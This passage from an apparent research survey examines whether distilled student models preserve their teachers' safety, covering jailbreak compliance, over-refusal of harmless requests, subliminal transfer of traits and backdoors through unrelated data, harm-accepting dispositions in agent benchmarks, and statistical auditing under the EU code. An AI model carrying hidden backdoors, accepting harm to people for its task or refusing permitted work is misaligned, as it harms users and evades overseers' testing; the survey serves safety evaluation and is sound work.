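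The combination of templates seems to be the main cause, although Budathoki and colleagues argue that it is the student's template. In their experiments, the Llama student complied with 39.8% of HarmBench requests when both models used the chat template, 13.4% when only the student did, and 11.4% when only the teacher did.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) compares a student directly with its teacher. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student was Llama 3 8B trained on the teacher's answers. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 43, the teacher to 33, and Llama without that training to 23. The sample is small, but the student did worse than both other models, so it was clearly not a blend of them. On these prompts it also broke the one-way requirement that a student do no more harm than its teacher.

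Training a student on a teacher's safe refusals can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result for students trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini in order to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini itself 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation magnified this weakness. It also mentions a simpler possibility, that the new training made the students forget some of their original safety training. *DART* (2026) similarly reports a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the implicit constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe.

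The same models can improve in some behaviours and deteriorate in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models refused 32.00% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models. But under one kind of privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information in 49.70% of cases, compared with 96.53% for the instruction-tuned models.

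Distillation can also be designed to pass on only part of the teacher's behaviour. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a model altered to refuse so readily that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safe behaviour without its excessive refusals. A developer would prefer them to the teacher, but they would fail an exact simulation check because they answer requests that the teacher refuses.

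Whether a student refuses more or less often than its teacher can depend on the prompt template. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) reports refusal rates for a Gemma 3 student and its teacher before distillation began. With one template, the student refused 10% of harmless requests and the teacher 32%. With another, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. A comparison of the two models therefore has to specify a single template or hold for every template that customers' software might use.

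### A coding agent and its teacher

Agents' logs record every step, so they allow a closer look at how a student works. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model trained on Claude's logs of software tasks. It uses 284 trajectories (each the log of one attempt at a task) from the teacher and 498 from the student.

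The student used every type of action that the teacher used, but its choices were less varied. The entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower, which is like choosing among a quarter fewer equally common actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' actions was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). This is about half the divergence between different generations of the same model family (0.52), or between runs of one model in two different sets of surrounding software (0.53). But the student's successful trajectories shared only about a fifth (0.204) of the teacher's tool signatures (patterns of tool use).

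The share was 0.193 for failed trajectories. Oderinwale takes the difference as a sign that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a gap of one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of inclusion, which requires that the student do nothing the teacher doesn't do. It shows only that the student does everything the teacher does. The figure for tool signatures has the same limitation, because it is a share of the teacher's patterns. A safety claim would need the share of the student's patterns that the teacher also used. Even a low share would not show that inclusion fails, because the teacher may be capable of patterns that it did not use in 284 attempts.

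The student's narrower range of actions is evidence against exact inclusion, because if it concentrates on fewer actions, it must take some of them more often than the teacher does, like student D in the opening section. But the tasks also differed between student and teacher. At least 214 of the student's trajectories have no counterpart among the teacher's, and this alone could shift the averages.

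An observer can also detect limits to the resemblance. A classifier trained on agents' actions assigned 85.7% of unseen trajectories to the right agent, and the student was one of the two easiest agents to identify. The comparison depends on what the log records, since reading a test file looks the same as reading a password file if the log records only that an agent read a file.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

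In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave a model standing instructions to love a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of them, without the instructions about the animal. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it often named the chosen animal more frequently than it had before training.

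*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and that backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can pass to the student in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference changes which numbers it chooses, and the change depends on arbitrary details of its weights. A student with the same details can reproduce those numbers by adopting the preference, but in a student with different weights, the preference isn't linked to those numbers.

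It is less clear which feature of the numbers carries the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect, which suggests their order matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recorded only how often a teacher began with each number and drew new sequences from those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, which suggests order matters much less. The second result comes from models with only 160 million parameters, so the mechanism may differ between models.

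Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, one student named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty one. With a different training prompt, the last two figures were 97.9% and 13.0%.

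This fragility makes the trait harder to detect. A tester who leaves out the system prompt would find almost no sign of it, while customers whose software includes the prompt would see it at full strength. Testing only for the teacher's known trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a trait other than the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original one.

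Attitudes to human safety can also spread through ordinary training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept risks to people for the sake of its task and the other to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both could answer correctly. They then trained smaller models from other families or generations on these answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. They tested the smaller models on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding harm to people.

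| Model and measure | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, score on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Teacher, complies with HarmBench requests | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Teacher, avoids harm in ManagerBench | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student, score on unseen MMLU-Pro questions | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student, avoids harm in ManagerBench | 31.0% | 58.7% |
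| Granite-4.1-8B student, avoids harm in ManagerBench | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The two teachers score similarly on knowledge and refusals but very differently on ManagerBench, and their students inherited this difference. Refusal benchmarks did not rank the students consistently, so a developer who checked only exam scores and refusals would probably have missed the difference. When Tang and Yen ignored the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different text, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points but remained significant. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and it almost vanished when the student was Granite.

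These results limit what a check on chosen observations can establish. A relation that compares only the numbers two models write, or only their exam answers, doesn't measure how the models treat people. A full simulation relation would cover every visible action, but the student could still share its teacher's bad traits.

The developer also has to compare the student with the version of the teacher that was tested for safety, which may not be the version that wrote the training data. In the subliminal experiments, the teacher is an ordinary model with an extra instruction. If testers had examined that model only without the instruction, a student trained on its instructed output could acquire a trait that the tested model never showed.

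### Testing whether two models have the same outputs

A statistical test can look for differences without a list of behaviours to check. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formulates the question as a two-sample problem. An auditor draws prompts and completions from a reference model with distribution P and from another model with distribution Q, and decides whether the samples are compatible with P = Q. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

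MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent samples from P, y and y′ are independent samples from Q, and the kernel k measures how similar two texts are. One simple kernel is based on how many positions hold the same character or token in both texts. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. Even then, an estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor must work out how large a value chance alone could produce.

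This test needs only text, so an auditor can use it on a model available only through a company's interface. *DiFR* (2025) compares it with a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs more access to the reference model. In Zhu's test, the auditor draws one completion per prompt from the model under test and typically 100 from the reference, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the one completion among the 100. If the two models have the same distribution, all ranks are equally likely, so too many high or low ranks indicate a difference. With 500 prompts, the auditor needs 500 completions from the model under test and about 50,000 from the reference.

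The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In the worst case, the sample needed to compare two distributions grows with the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for long texts. *Model Equality Testing* suggests that fewer samples may be enough in practice, because language models normally put most of their probability on a few tokens at each position. But power also depends on whether the kernel is sensitive to the difference in question. A test with a kernel that compares characters would quickly detect a new greeting at the start of every reply, but it might miss one harmful reply in a thousand.

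Counting harmful replies directly is more sensitive to harm, but it still takes large samples. The next table gives a standard estimate of how many replies each model must produce for an 80% chance of detecting that the student gives harmful replies twice as often as the teacher, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Teacher's rate of harm | Student's rate of harm | Texts needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
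| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

These are averages over whatever prompts the auditor samples, and behaviour tied to rare inputs can escape any feasible amount of sampling.

Equality is also the wrong target for most students, because a distilled or quantised model almost certainly has a different distribution from its teacher. Given a large enough sample, a test will reject equality even if the student is safer, and on a small sample it may fail to reject equality only because it has little power.

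Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an established one. They start by assuming that the new drug is worse by more than a stated margin, then check whether the data rule this out. A developer could use the same test to compare how often a student and its teacher do harm. If both models do harm in 2% of texts, about 2,400 texts from each give an 80% chance of showing that the student's rate is less than one percentage point higher. This is a one-way comparison, like simulation with a tolerance, but it covers only one kind of harm and one distribution of prompts.

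### Reusing safety evidence under the European code

Under the voluntary European code described in the opening section, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model needs no independent external evaluation. The provider judges this separately for each major risk, so a student might be exempt from evaluation for biological weapons risk but not for cyber-attack risk.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also normally requires the reference model to have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can be used instead if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some evidence may therefore come from a model that never went through the code's own assessment.

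The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the code, a provider is presumed to know enough about its own models. A company that distilled a competitor's model from its published answers would probably not know enough to rely on the competitor's safety evidence.

The similarity conditions described earlier cover scores on "light-weight" benchmarks and known differences in capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. "Propensities" includes what Tang and Yen measured and the changes in refusals after distillation.

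When information is incomplete, the provider must allow a wide enough safety margin, and it must justify the whole comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. In return, it does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that such a model is also exempt from the requirement to publish a summary of its safety report.

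The condition about known differences helps only if someone has looked for differences, and the code no longer requires outside evaluators, who might have looked. The exemption would be much safer if providers first had to compare the two models' refusals and other propensities on the same prompts, using a one-sided test with a stated margin.
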